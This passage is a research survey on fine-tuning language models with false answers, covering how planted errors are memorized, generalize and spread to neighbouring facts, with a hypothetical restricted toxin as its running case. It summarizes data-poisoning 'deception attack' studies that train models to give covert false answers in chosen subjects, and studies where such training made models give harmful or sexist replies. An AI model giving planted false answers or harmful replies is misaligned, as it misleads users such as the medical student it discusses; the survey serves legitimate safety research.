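One task was adding four-digit numbers. Du and colleagues gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums a random wrong total that differed from the correct one in every digit, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. The other task asked about relationships between invented people. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a model has to recall that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. The researchers also replaced 5% of the answers in this task with random ones.

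The models learned the rule before they memorized the wrong answers. By step 4,000 of training, the addition model gave the correct answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had only seen wrong totals for them. After step 5,000 it began switching to the wrong totals. By the end of training it gave the wrong totals for nearly all the corrupted sums while still solving nearly all new sums correctly.

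Du and colleagues then read the model's intermediate layers to see what each would give as the first digit of the total, the only digit they examined, if it were the final layer. For the corrupted sums, layer 2 gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized false digit about 10% of the time. By layer 3, those figures were about 0% and 100%. The model had computed something close to the right answer and overridden it just before replying. In the relationship task, a linear probe recovered the correct person from a middle layer in more than 30% of the corrupted cases, compared with 5% for guessing.

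The model also relied on the reasoning behind the true answers to produce the memorized errors. When Du and colleagues erased its internal record of the intermediate person (Drew, in the example), it became worse at reproducing memorized false answers, even though it could in principle have linked each question directly to its false answer. In the addition model, memorization made small, specific changes. One neuron normally responded strongly to totals in certain ranges. For a sum whose true total was 7564 but which the training data gave as 6108, the neuron's response fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern of responses stayed largely the same. Restoring the neurons' responses from before memorization removed most of the false answers and barely affected new sums.

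If a large model stored false toxin answers this way, it would keep both the harmless and the hazardous knowledge behind them. However, 95% of the training examples followed the correct rule, which made the conditions favourable, and Du and colleagues expect generalization to collapse as noise increases. They also trained the models from scratch and leave the effect of earlier knowledge to future work.

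Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used much more noise. Their networks learned addition on a clock face with 113 positions, where a total that passes the top starts again from zero. They trained on half of all possible sums and gave up to 80% of those a random wrong answer. At 80% noise, the networks answered new sums poorly, but Liu and Lu found that the networks still contained the correct rule.

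Liu and Lu could find the correct method in networks trained on noisy data because they knew what it should look like. In networks trained on correct sums, each neuron's weights rise and fall in a regular wave as the numbers go around the clock. Liu and Lu therefore kept only the strongest wave in each neuron of the networks trained on noisy data. The filtered networks solved new sums almost perfectly, and the discarded part contained most of what the networks had memorized about the false answers.

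The threshold arithmetic helps explain why the rule survived. With 112 possible wrong answers, each error, such as "seven too high", accounts for only about 0.7% of the training examples, while the true rule accounts for 20%, about 28 times as many as any single error.

Liu and Lu also tried to separate the rule from the errors without using the wave pattern. They ranked whole neurons by importance and removed those that seemed to serve memorization. This improved accuracy far less than the filter did, because the rule and the memorized errors were spread across the same neurons. Toxicology has no comparable formula. A model might still contain the right treatment for the related toxin, but a developer would have no filter to recover it, and deleting the neurons that seem responsible for the false answers could also remove good knowledge.

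Liu and Lu's results also complicate the claim that networks learn simple patterns before exceptions. Early in training, their networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones, and the same happened on MNIST. They suggest that when every update uses the whole training set, as in their experiments, each mislabelled example can have a larger effect on the weights than a correct one. A developer therefore cannot assume that a network will always learn general knowledge before errors.

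Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found that wrong labels mainly changed the layers most involved in the task, while the models' attention patterns, which govern how they relate words to each other, stayed fairly stable. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning on errors leaves much of a model's internal processing intact, but it does not show that the model retains a particular fact.

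### Scattered errors against one false rule

The errors were random in the experiments of Du and colleagues and of Liu and Lu. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares random errors with consistent ones. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random mistakes in one version and followed a false rule in the other, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

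Krestnikov needed a measure that didn't reward the truth merely because random errors divide among many alternatives. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and divides the other 0.5 equally among ten wrong ones, the correct answer beats each rival by ten to one, but the model has no preference for truth over falsehood as a whole. He therefore listed every wrong answer that his error generator could produce for a problem and calculated:

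share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)].

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. These are the average shares:

| Model size (parameters) | Against random errors | Against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

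At 86 million parameters, the model preferred correct answers to random errors by a modest margin. The usual method, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, gave a much higher score of 87.4%. The smaller models' low scores don't mean that they preferred errors, because small models assign some probability to wrong answers they have never seen. On a related set of problems, even a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without any errors scored only 64.1%.

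When the false solutions followed consistent rules, models of every size showed no preference for the true ones. The scores are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter and therefore more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. He also found no preference for the truth when he replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan".

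When consistent errors outnumbered correct answers, the smallest model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer a probability of 36.1%, compared with the 20% it would have given by matching the frequencies in its training data.

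The difference also showed in the models' written answers. At 86 million parameters, a model trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, while one trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. Part of this gap arises because random errors spread probability over many wrong answers. A model that writes its most probable answer can then be right even when the wrong answers together are more probable than the correct one. The higher accuracy still benefits the medical student, who sees only the written answer.

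Krestnikov first explained the preference for truth as a form of compression. One correct rule summarizes thousands of correct answers, whereas unrelated errors must each be stored separately, so a model might tend to learn whatever takes less space to store. If so, making a false rule more complicated should strengthen the preference for truth. He tested this by increasing the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share did not rise. It was 55.6% with one constant and 51.3% with 64. In another test, he replaced one false rule with two, assigned to problems at random. The score on the usual one-at-a-time comparison rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share stayed at about 48%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that these experiments had shown compression at work, and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated them.

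The false rule with one constant is also an exception to the main finding. Although it was perfectly consistent, models of every size favoured the correct answer, whose share ranged from 55.6% to 63.0%. The rule falsified only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. *Shape of Thought* describes a possibly related result by Havrilla and Iyer, in which language models tolerated many isolated miscalculations but were highly sensitive to a few logical errors that corrupted every later step. A falsehood confined to one step of an otherwise sound procedure may spread less than one that affects every step, but there is too little evidence to rely on this.

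The predictability of the errors seems to matter more than their complexity. In a further experiment, the wrong answer varied between problems, but one visible digit in each problem determined it. At 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was 56.6% against random errors, 49.3% against one consistent rule, and 43.7% when the digit determined the error. Krestnikov's data cannot show whether the models moved towards the false answers or only became less sure of the correct one. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer determined by the digit.

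Even Krestnikov's largest models are small by current standards, and all of them were trained on true and false statements at the same time. A coherent false account of a toxin may have less effect on a model that has already learned the truth about it.

### What this predicts for a restricted topic

If the thousand false toxin answers are random errors, a model should store most of them as separate exceptions. It would repeat them when asked the training questions or very similar ones, and otherwise answer from what it already knew. It would usually tell the student the correct treatment for the related toxin. Probes should often recover the correct answer even when the model gives a memorized false one, and a modest amount of retain data should help preserve nearby knowledge.

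This prediction is weaker when every answer on the topic is false. The model can still draw on its earlier training, but nothing in the false answers would move it back towards the truth.

If the false answers are consistent, the model may learn the rule behind them and apply it to questions it has never seen, so its mistakes should follow a pattern. If the false account says that an antidote works because the toxin blocks a particular receptor, the student may get the same antidote and explanation for the related toxin. Preventing this would take more retain data, or retain data that clearly shows where the false rule stops. Krestnikov's experiment with the visible digit suggests that models can use a feature of the question to decide which falsehood applies. The toxin's name might be such a feature and limit the false rule to that toxin, unless the model applies the rule to the whole family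 of toxins.

A pretrained model could also find a pattern in errors that look random. Unlike an untrained network, it has already learned the correct answers, so it can detect that the new ones are false and could fit all thousand with one rule: answer questions about toxins wrongly. The models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned on wrong answers behaved much like this, answering new questions of the same kind wrongly. LoRA might encourage this shortcut. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites work by Kim and colleagues that attributes LoRA's resistance to label noise to its limited capacity for memorization, and one general rule takes up less capacity than a thousand separate wrong answers.

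A tester could tell these outcomes apart by reading the model's mistakes on new toxin questions. If the model kept naming the antidote it was trained to give, that would suggest it had learned the false account, whereas newly invented errors would suggest it had learned to answer wrongly.

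## Whether wrong answers stay inside the chosen topic

A developer who trains a model on false answers about one toxin wants the errors to stop at that toxin. But the training pairs don't mark where the restricted topic ends, so how far the errors spread depends on which questions the model treats as similar.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, studied this problem with photographs. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, dogs, trucks and ships, and relabelled each one "animal" or "object", so no label identified an image as a cat. They then changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". Cats make up a tenth of the images, so 3% of all the labels were wrong.

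After a standard image network was trained until it reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, it classified about 30% of new cats as objects but made few such errors on other animals. The errors could have spread to all the animals, since cats and dogs were both labeled as animals, or thinly across every kind of image.

Because 70% of the cats still had the right label, a network that followed the majority would have called every cat an animal. This one instead mislabelled about 30% of cats, matching the error rate in its training data. Nakkiran and Bansal also mislabelled one of the ten original classes as another, at rates from zero to 100%. The error rate on new images rose roughly in step with the mislabelling rate, with no sudden jump when false labels began to outnumber true ones.

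They call it distributional generalization when a network's answers to new examples reproduce the pattern of its answers in training, including where the errors fall. This also held for more complicated errors. When they kept half the labels in each class and changed 20% to a second class and 30% to a third, the network confused the same classes on new images in similar proportions. Decision trees, a much older method, did the same with DNA sequences.

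### The boundary a network can detect

Let x be a new image, L(x) the group it belongs to, y the label it would have in the noisy training data, and f(x) the network's answer. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that

(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y).

Someone who saw only each image's group and label would find it hard to tell the network's answers from the training labels. The probability that f(x) is "object" should be about 0.3 for cats and about zero for dogs.

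The conjecture covers only groups that the network can distinguish. In the paper, a grouping counts as distinguishable if a fresh network of the same kind, trained on the same number of images but with group labels, puts new images in the right group with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. The two sides of the formula should then differ by no more than ε.

A simpler type of network failed to confine the errors to cats. Nakkiran and Bansal explain that this network cannot properly tell cats from dogs even when it is trained on correct labels. It therefore treats 5,000 cats with 1,500 wrong labels and 5,000 dogs with none as one group of 10,000 animals with an error rate of 15%, so it should label about 15% of the dogs as objects too.

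The same arithmetic applies to the toxins. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 false answers about the restricted toxin and 250 correct ones about the related toxin. A model that can detect the developer's boundary between the two should answer falsely about the first and correctly about the second. A model that can't detect it, and treats the toxins as one group, has learned from data in which 80% of the answers are false, so it would give the medical student a false answer about four times in five.

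Whether a model answers wrongly may depend on a question's wording instead of its subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examines false associations that language models form between sentence patterns and subject areas. One model answered some questions correctly when they used the sentence pattern usual for their subject, but wrongly when they used a pattern usual for a different subject. If most of the toxin questions given false answers in training began with "What is the mechanism of", a model might partly associate false answers with that phrase. It might then also give wrong answers to harmless pharmacology questions, which often begin the same way.

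Nakkiran and Bansal proved their conjecture only for the nearest-neighbour classifier, a simple method that gives each new item the label of the most similar training example. The nearest match for a new cat is usually another cat, and 30% of the training cats are labelled "object". Similarly, if the training data combine false answers about the restricted toxin with correct answers about music and tax law, the nearest match for the student's question is a false answer. A language model is far more complex and can draw on what it learned earlier, but the comparison suggests that retain data mainly protect the questions they resemble.

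For other methods, the conjecture rests on experiments, and Nakkiran and Bansal say they do not know exactly when it holds. It fails for ensembles, which combine the votes of several networks and follow the majority label more closely. It also guarantees little about small groups, because ε applies to the data as a whole. If ε is 0.01 and questions about the related toxin make up half a percent of the data, a model could answer all of them wrongly and still satisfy the formula. The conjecture covers only new examples drawn from the same source as the training data, so it does not apply to a toxin that is missing from that data.

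Stopping training early, a common response to label noise, would probably not help the developer. When Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network on the more complicated errors, its mistakes on new images stayed close to its mistakes on the training images throughout, so it never learned the errors without also repeating them on similar images.

### False answers in one trivia subject

The closest test with language models used trivia. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 question-answer pairs, 300 each on geography, history, science, music and films. In each version of the training data, all the answers in one subject were false and the rest were correct. Each false answer was the same type of thing as the correct one, such as another actor for *Forrest Gump* or another year for "Bohemian Rhapsody".

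The researchers fine-tuned four models on each version and asked them 100 new questions per subject. They counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the original model had answered the same question correctly. These are the average rates:

| Model | False answers in the chosen subject | False answers in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.72% | 2.98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.80% | 4.64% |
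| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.15% | 4.94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.31% | 4.38% |

The training settings also differed. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, went through the data 25 times and GPT-4o only three, so the table does not fairly compare how easily each model learns to give false answers.

The false answers did not form a consistent account. For example, knowing that a model should name Leonardo DiCaprio as the star of *Forrest Gump* gives no clue to the false answer about *Mulan*. If the models had only memorized 300 exceptions, they would have answered new film questions correctly. The high rates of wrong answers in the chosen subject suggest that they instead learned to answer questions in that subject wrongly.

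Still, every training answer in the chosen subject was false, so full distributional generalization would give error rates near 100%. The models' earlier knowledge may have kept some answers correct. The models may also not have learned all the false training answers, which can't be checked because Vaugrante and colleagues report results only for new questions.

The published version, *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* (2026), reports that training a model to give false answers only on chosen topics also works for high-stakes and ideologically charged subjects.

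### What the correct examples contributed

The low rates in the other subjects offer the student limited reassurance, because the training data included 300 correct answers for each of those subjects. In the photograph experiment, the network likewise learned from 5,000 correctly labelled dogs. Both experiments show that errors can stay within a group when correct examples cover everything around it. The student is asking about a toxin that may have no correct examples in the training data.

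The trivia subjects are also far apart. A question about a river and one about a pop song share few names or ideas, and a model can usually tell them apart from a single word. But two related toxins may cause the same symptoms, act on the same receptor and have treatments that differ in only one detail, which makes it harder for a model to learn where the false answers should stop.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to give harmful answers across a wider topic than its training examples suggest. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. In one version, the poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data. They then asked general questions with and without a reference to fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each form.

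The model gave no harmful answers to the plain questions. But it gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, and 1.4% of the time when asked about planning a seafood dinner party with historical figures. The safe recipes had kept the behaviour out of ordinary conversation, but it had spread from fish recipes to other subjects connected with the sea.

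These rates are low, and they measure harmful replies, not factual errors. The experiment also shows how a standard test can miss this kind of spread. The model scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that often draw false answers, but Dubiński and colleagues asked those questions without mentioning fish or the sea.

A developer could try to limit wrong answers to the restricted topic by adding correct examples that share features with it, such as safe fish recipes or accurate answers about related toxins. In the fish data, the word "fish" always appeared with poison, so the data didn't train the model to treat the two separately.

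### How much of the damage comes from false answers

Even the 3% to 5% error rates in the other trivia subjects may have little to do with training on false answers. Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the questions that the original model had answered correctly, about 97% of them, so its error rate started at zero and any change to the model could only raise it. A model that had guessed correctly the first time might guess wrongly the next. The fine-tuned models had also learned to give very short answers, which might affect their accuracy.

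The 2025 paper reports no control model fine-tuned on 1,500 correct answers, which would show how many of these errors come from fine-tuning alone. Its error rates are therefore best read as upper estimates of how much the false answers reduced accuracy on the other subjects. If such a control had made errors 2% of the time, the false answers would account for only about one percentage point of GPT-4o's 2.98%.

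In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of a nine-billion-parameter model on text containing false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. As a control, they trained another copy on the same text with the true capitals. The copy trained on false statements scored 4.39 percentage points below the original model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, but only 0.31 points below the control, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they repeated the comparison with statements about the spleen, the two gaps were 8.0 and 0.2 points.

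Most of this damage came from the additional training, which can make a model forget things whether or not the new text is true. Without the control, a developer might have blamed nearly all of it on the false statements.

Accuracy changed more in some subjects than the averages suggest. Training on false statements about capitals lowered accuracy on MMLU's Global Facts questions by 12 points from the original model's level, while training on false statements about the spleen lowered it by 2. On College Medicine, the spleen training lowered accuracy by 9.2 points and the capitals training by 0.6. The damage appears to be concentrated near the trained topic. However, these figures compare the models with the original, not with the copies trained on true statements, so the losses could come from extra training on a subject rather than from the falsehoods.

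### False trivia without correct answers

Vaugrante and colleagues also included no correct answers when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 false answers to random trivia questions. They then gave the models 150 prompts designed to provoke offensive replies, sampled ten replies to each prompt, and kept the most toxic, as scored from 0 to 1 by an automatic classifier. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When asked to comment on the importance of feminism, the fine-tuned Gemini model replied that men are superior to women.

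The comparison again lacks a control trained on correct trivia. The classifier also scored the prompt and the reply together, so if fine-tuning made the replies shorter, the provocative prompt would make up more of the text and could raise the score by itself. However, the paper quotes offensive replies, which show that shorter replies aren't the whole explanation.

A follow-up study makes the short format a less likely cause. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 false trivia answers. They used a judge model to rate the harmfulness of replies to new prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. Average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71. The researchers then trained the same models on correct answers to the trivia questions, and the average fell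 to 0.43. For the largest model, it fell from 0.80 to 0.18. Training on more short answers should not have reduced the harm if the short format were enough to cause it.

This retraining still doesn't replace the missing control, because the models had already learned the false answers. It also shows that correct examples added later may only partly repair the damage, especially in the smaller models.

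The two experiments measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether the correct answers kept the errors within one subject in the first, or whether leaving them out allowed the harm to spread in the second. Vaugrante and colleagues counted factual errors in the models trained on mixed data and toxic replies in those trained only on false answers. A model could still answer questions about music and geography correctly and become more offensive, or the correct answers in training could prevent both kinds of harm. Measuring both outcomes in both sets of models would settle this.

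### A test at the edge of the topic

To find out what would happen to the student, a tester would need questions at different distances in subject matter from the restricted toxin, none of them in the training data. The nearest could ask how to treat poisoning by the related toxin. Others could cover poisons that act differently, ordinary pharmacology and, much further away, contract law. Plotting the loss of accuracy against distance would give a ripple curve. Some questions should also resemble the restricted ones in wording but not in subject, to show which kind of similarity spreads the wrong answers.

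The tester would compare the model with a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions, or on harmless questions of similar difficulty if the correct answers are too dangerous to use. Both should get the same amount of training, on answers written in the same style. With 100 test questions at each distance from the restricted topic, error rates of 3% and 1% would differ by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, the same difference would be about three standard errors.

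Scoring should count every wrong answer, not only repetitions of the trained falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu showed why with a guessing game. A model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a group of four cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. One model's answers led to the right city 88.1% of the time after training on true statements and 61.7% after training on false ones, a drop of 26.4 percentage points. The false capital was chosen only 10.3 points more often. Most of the additional errors were cities that did not appear in the false statement, so a search for the trained falsehood would have missed them.

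Finally, the tester could train more copies of the model, each with correct answers added at a single distance from the restricted topic. If correct answers about the related toxin preserved only the model's knowledge of that toxin, a developer would need examples for every neighbouring topic worth keeping. If they also preserved its knowledge of more distantly related poisons, a small set of examples close to the boundary might be enough.

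## How overwriting one fact damages others

Training a model on false answers about one toxin can damage what it knows about another because the two sets of facts share weights. Researchers call this interference, and it can happen even if the model never learns a rule that covers both toxins.

A contradictory update is training on a statement that conflicts with something the model already represents as true. If the model already represents the facts about the restricted toxin accurately, every false answer about it is a contradictory update. True statements can be contradictory updates too. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that news of a real change in the world conflicts in the same way with what a model learned earlier. Experiments on keeping models up to date are therefore also evidence about the effects of training on false answers.

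### How one fact can move another

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe interference with a simplified picture of how a model stores facts. Each subject, such as a toxin, has a key k, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer has its own list, u. A table W holds all the facts, and the model scores answer y for subject x as

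score = u_y · (W k_x),

where the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The model gives the answer with the highest score.

One training step on subject j with target answer a changes the table. It therefore also changes the score of answer y for any other subject h:

change = η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h)

Here η is the step size, and ū is the average of all the answers' lists, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If the keys have length one, the overlap is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

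Suppose the model is almost certain that antidote A treats the restricted toxin, and a developer trains it to answer B. The average ū is then nearly the same as A's list, so training lowers A's score and raises B's. Suppose each score moves by 1 for the restricted toxin. Antidote A also treats the related toxin, where A starts with a score of 5 and B with 4. If the overlap between the two toxins is 0.6, A falls to 4.4 and B rises to 4.6, so the model gives the medical student the wrong antidote. If the overlap is 0.2, the scores become 4.8 and 4.2, and the model still answers correctly.

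The formula also suggests why contradictory updates might do more harm than new facts. With a new fact, the model gives no answer a high probability, so ū is a blend of many answers and training makes each slightly less likely. If the model already gives the correct answer a high probability, a contradictory update mostly makes that answer less likely, and neighbouring facts may share it.

Damage accumulates over many updates. In the simplified picture, the chance of forgetting a fact rises with the number of updates multiplied by their average squared overlap with it, so doubling the overlap raises the chance as much as quadrupling the number of updates. The chance is lower if the model initially scored the correct answer well above the alternatives. Kaplan and colleagues use the theory only to predict which facts are more likely to be forgotten, not how many a model will forget.

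They tested the role of overlap by teaching a model with 1.5 billion parameters which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes. After a million such facts, the model's accuracy on the countries of real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the realistic names but by only about 4 with the codes, although it had learned all the invented facts in both cases. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names in which they had replaced one or two pieces with pieces of code:

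| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Fall in accuracy on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They measured similarity before any fine-tuning, so before training a model on false answers, a developer could in principle estimate which neighbouring facts are most at risk.

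The choice of answer made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented ones or codes, a million facts about realistically named places still lowered scores by 38 to 41 points. Picking a different wrong antidote might therefore do little to protect what the model knows about the related toxin. However, all the subjects in this experiment were new to the model, whereas it already knows the restricted toxin.

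### Where the damage happens

A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which carry information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and appear to store many of the model's facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) investigated which kind of layer is damaged when a model learns something new.

Researchers trained a small model on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six details such as a birthplace and an employer, and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its knowledge of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

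The model's attention patterns barely changed during the collapse. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main results in a simple network that had no attention layers and only had to match random keys to values. They conclude that learning new key-value pairs corrupts the old ones, mostly in the feed-forward layers.

Even these new facts conflicted with the model's existing answers, because it already gave confident wrong answers about people it had never encountered. Training had to undo those guesses before the model could learn the right answers. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its original training, they saw no rapid collapse. Its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, so more training on a subject is not harmful in itself.

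*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports that editing one fact can also distort a model's internal representations of other entities, sometimes destroying the overall pattern they form. This happened in small models trained on artificial networks of facts, and in existing Llama and Mamba models when the facts were about the days of the week.

### New facts and contradictory ones

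Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared new facts with contradictory ones directly. They taught a model 2,000 facts, followed by 1,000 new ones about invented subjects, such as the mother tongue of a fictional person. They then trained it on statements that contradicted some or all of those 1,000 facts, and tested the original 2,000, which neither set of updates concerned. These are the results for GPT-2 small, with training free to change all the weights:

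| Latest update | Original facts still correct |
|---|---|
| 1,000 new facts | about 93% |
| 10 contradictory facts | 10.7% |
| 100 contradictory facts | 23.8% |
| 1,000 contradictory facts | 18.2% |

The new facts did little damage, but ten contradictory ones made the model lose unrelated facts, leaving it with about a tenth of its original facts. The model learned at least 99% of the contradictory statements in each case, but not very thoroughly, since it gave the new answer to only 43% to 58% of reworded versions.

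Surprisingly, ten contradictory facts did more harm than a thousand. Results for ten varied widely between runs, so chance may explain some of the difference. Repetition may also matter. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence moved a model's weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, and cites earlier work in which forgetting increased with the distance moved. Training a model on a few false answers until it repeats them perfectly might therefore do more damage than a developer would expect from so few.

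Clemente and colleagues tried to protect the original facts by changing only neurons that earlier training had rarely used. With 8,000 of these neurons, the model kept 90.9% of the original facts after ten contradictory updates but learned only 2% of the contradictory statements. With 20,000, it kept 73.5% of the original facts and learned 75.2% of the contradictory statements. After 1,000 contradictory updates, the model with 20,000 neurons had learned nearly all of the contradictory statements but kept only 7.7% of the original facts.

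Specialised editing methods had similar trouble. MEMIT, which locates and rewrites many facts at once, preserved 60.5% of the original facts when given 1,000 contradictory updates, but only 19.8% of the updates took effect.

The comparison between contradictory and new facts is not entirely fair. When training could change all the weights, the model needed twice as many passes through the data to learn the contradictory facts, and the extra training could have caused some of the forgetting. But Clemente and colleagues also ran both kinds of update with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, using the same settings for each. The contradictory updates still did far more damage, even though the models struggled to learn them, so extra training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

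A more serious limitation is that the models are small and old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest model tested, GPT-J, has six billion parameters, though Clemente and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-J and in the largest version of GPT-2. The original facts were also unusually fragile, because the models had learned them in a short fine-tuning run. The treatment for a common poisoning appears in many of the documents a modern model is trained on, and Kaplan and colleagues' theory implies that such firmly learned facts should be harder to dislodge. The experiment is therefore better evidence that contradictions do extra damage than it is of how much a current model would lose.

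Clemente and colleagues suggest identifying contradictory examples before training. Simple classifiers using a model's activations and gradients could label facts as familiar, new or contradictory with about 95% accuracy. Someone updating a model's general knowledge could then leave out the contradictory ones. This is less useful for a restricted topic, because the false answers that matter most for safety are those that contradict what the model knows. If the model doesn't know the hazardous answer, a false one contradicts nothing but also protects against little.

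### Damage at a distance

Newer models also lose facts when researchers plant a single falsehood. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured these losses in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* using FACTPROP, a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. They checked the facts against the public database Wikidata. Two facts are one step apart if they share an entity. For example, the capital of France is one step from other facts about France, and further from facts about the people, places or companies those facts mention.

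The researchers tested four models with between 2 and 31 billion parameters. For each update, they chose a plausible false answer, such as Lyon for the capital of France, and generated 150 question-answer pairs that expressed it in different ways. To protect the rest of the model's knowledge, they added 400 factual questions from distant parts of the network and 100 questions of other kinds, so more than three quarters of the training examples had nothing to do with the false fact. They then fine-tuned the model on this mix with LoRA.

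The flip rate is the share of facts answered correctly before an update that are answered wrongly after it. At distance d,

flip rate = F_d / C_d,

where C_d is the number of tested facts that the model answered correctly beforehand and F_d is the number of those it then got wrong. Zhang and colleagues sampled up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five steps. If a model knew 24 of the 30 before the update and lost 8 of them, the flip rate would be 8/24, or 33%. The six facts it didn't know would not count.

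Across about 139,000 tests, the average flip rate was 36%. It was 37.7% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 52.4% for the 9-billion, 33.6% for the 27-billion and 21.3% for the 31-billion. The largest model did best, but the rate didn't fall steadily with size.

These rates form a kind of ripple curve when plotted against distance from the changed fact, measured in steps through the network. In tests on the 9-billion-parameter model, the flip rate was 93.9% at one step, 79.6% at two and still 74.6% at five. Facts that shared an entity with the false one flipped most often, but beyond them the rate fell only slightly with distance. This is discouraging for the medical student, whose question about a related toxin would probably fall within a step or two of the restricted one. It also raises the possibility that much of the damage had little to do with the particular fact the researchers changed.

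In all four models, facts with popular answers also flipped more often than facts with rare ones. Zhang and colleagues measured an answer's popularity by counting the facts in the network that shared it. The United States, for example, is the answer to many questions. If toxicology works the same way, false training about an obscure toxin could harm knowledge of a widely used antidote more than knowledge of an obscure one.

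Some of those losses may have been lucky guesses. A model that is unsure where a company is based may say the United States and often be right, and a small change could lead it to guess something else. FACTPROP required only one correct answer before the update. Kaplan and colleagues used a stricter test, classing a fact as well known only if the model answered correctly under 20 different sets of example questions.

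Zhang and colleagues also report that changing a popular fact spreads more errors than changing a rare one, but the evidence for this is weaker. The pattern was clearest in the 9-billion-parameter model and noisier in the others. Even in that model, average flip rates in a later set of tests were 80.5% after changes to popular facts and 85.1% after changes to rare ones.

Similar names explain few of the flips. When the changed entity and the tested one had nearly identical names, the flip rate was 63.5%, but such pairs made up only 0.8% of the tests. For pairs with the least similar names, the rate was still about 35%. This is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding about overlap, because similar spelling is only one source of overlap. Two toxins with completely different names can have similar keys inside the model because they act on the same receptor and appear in the same chapters.

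### How much of the damage comes from contradiction

FACTPROP can't show how much of the damage came from the false fact. Zhang and colleagues describe a control set of 50 unrelated questions to detect general decline, but report no scores for it. They also did not train matching copies of the model on true answers, with Paris in place of Lyon and everything else the same. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some flips came from fine-tuning itself. A model could go through about 1,300 training steps to learn one new answer (up to eight passes through 650 examples in batches of four).

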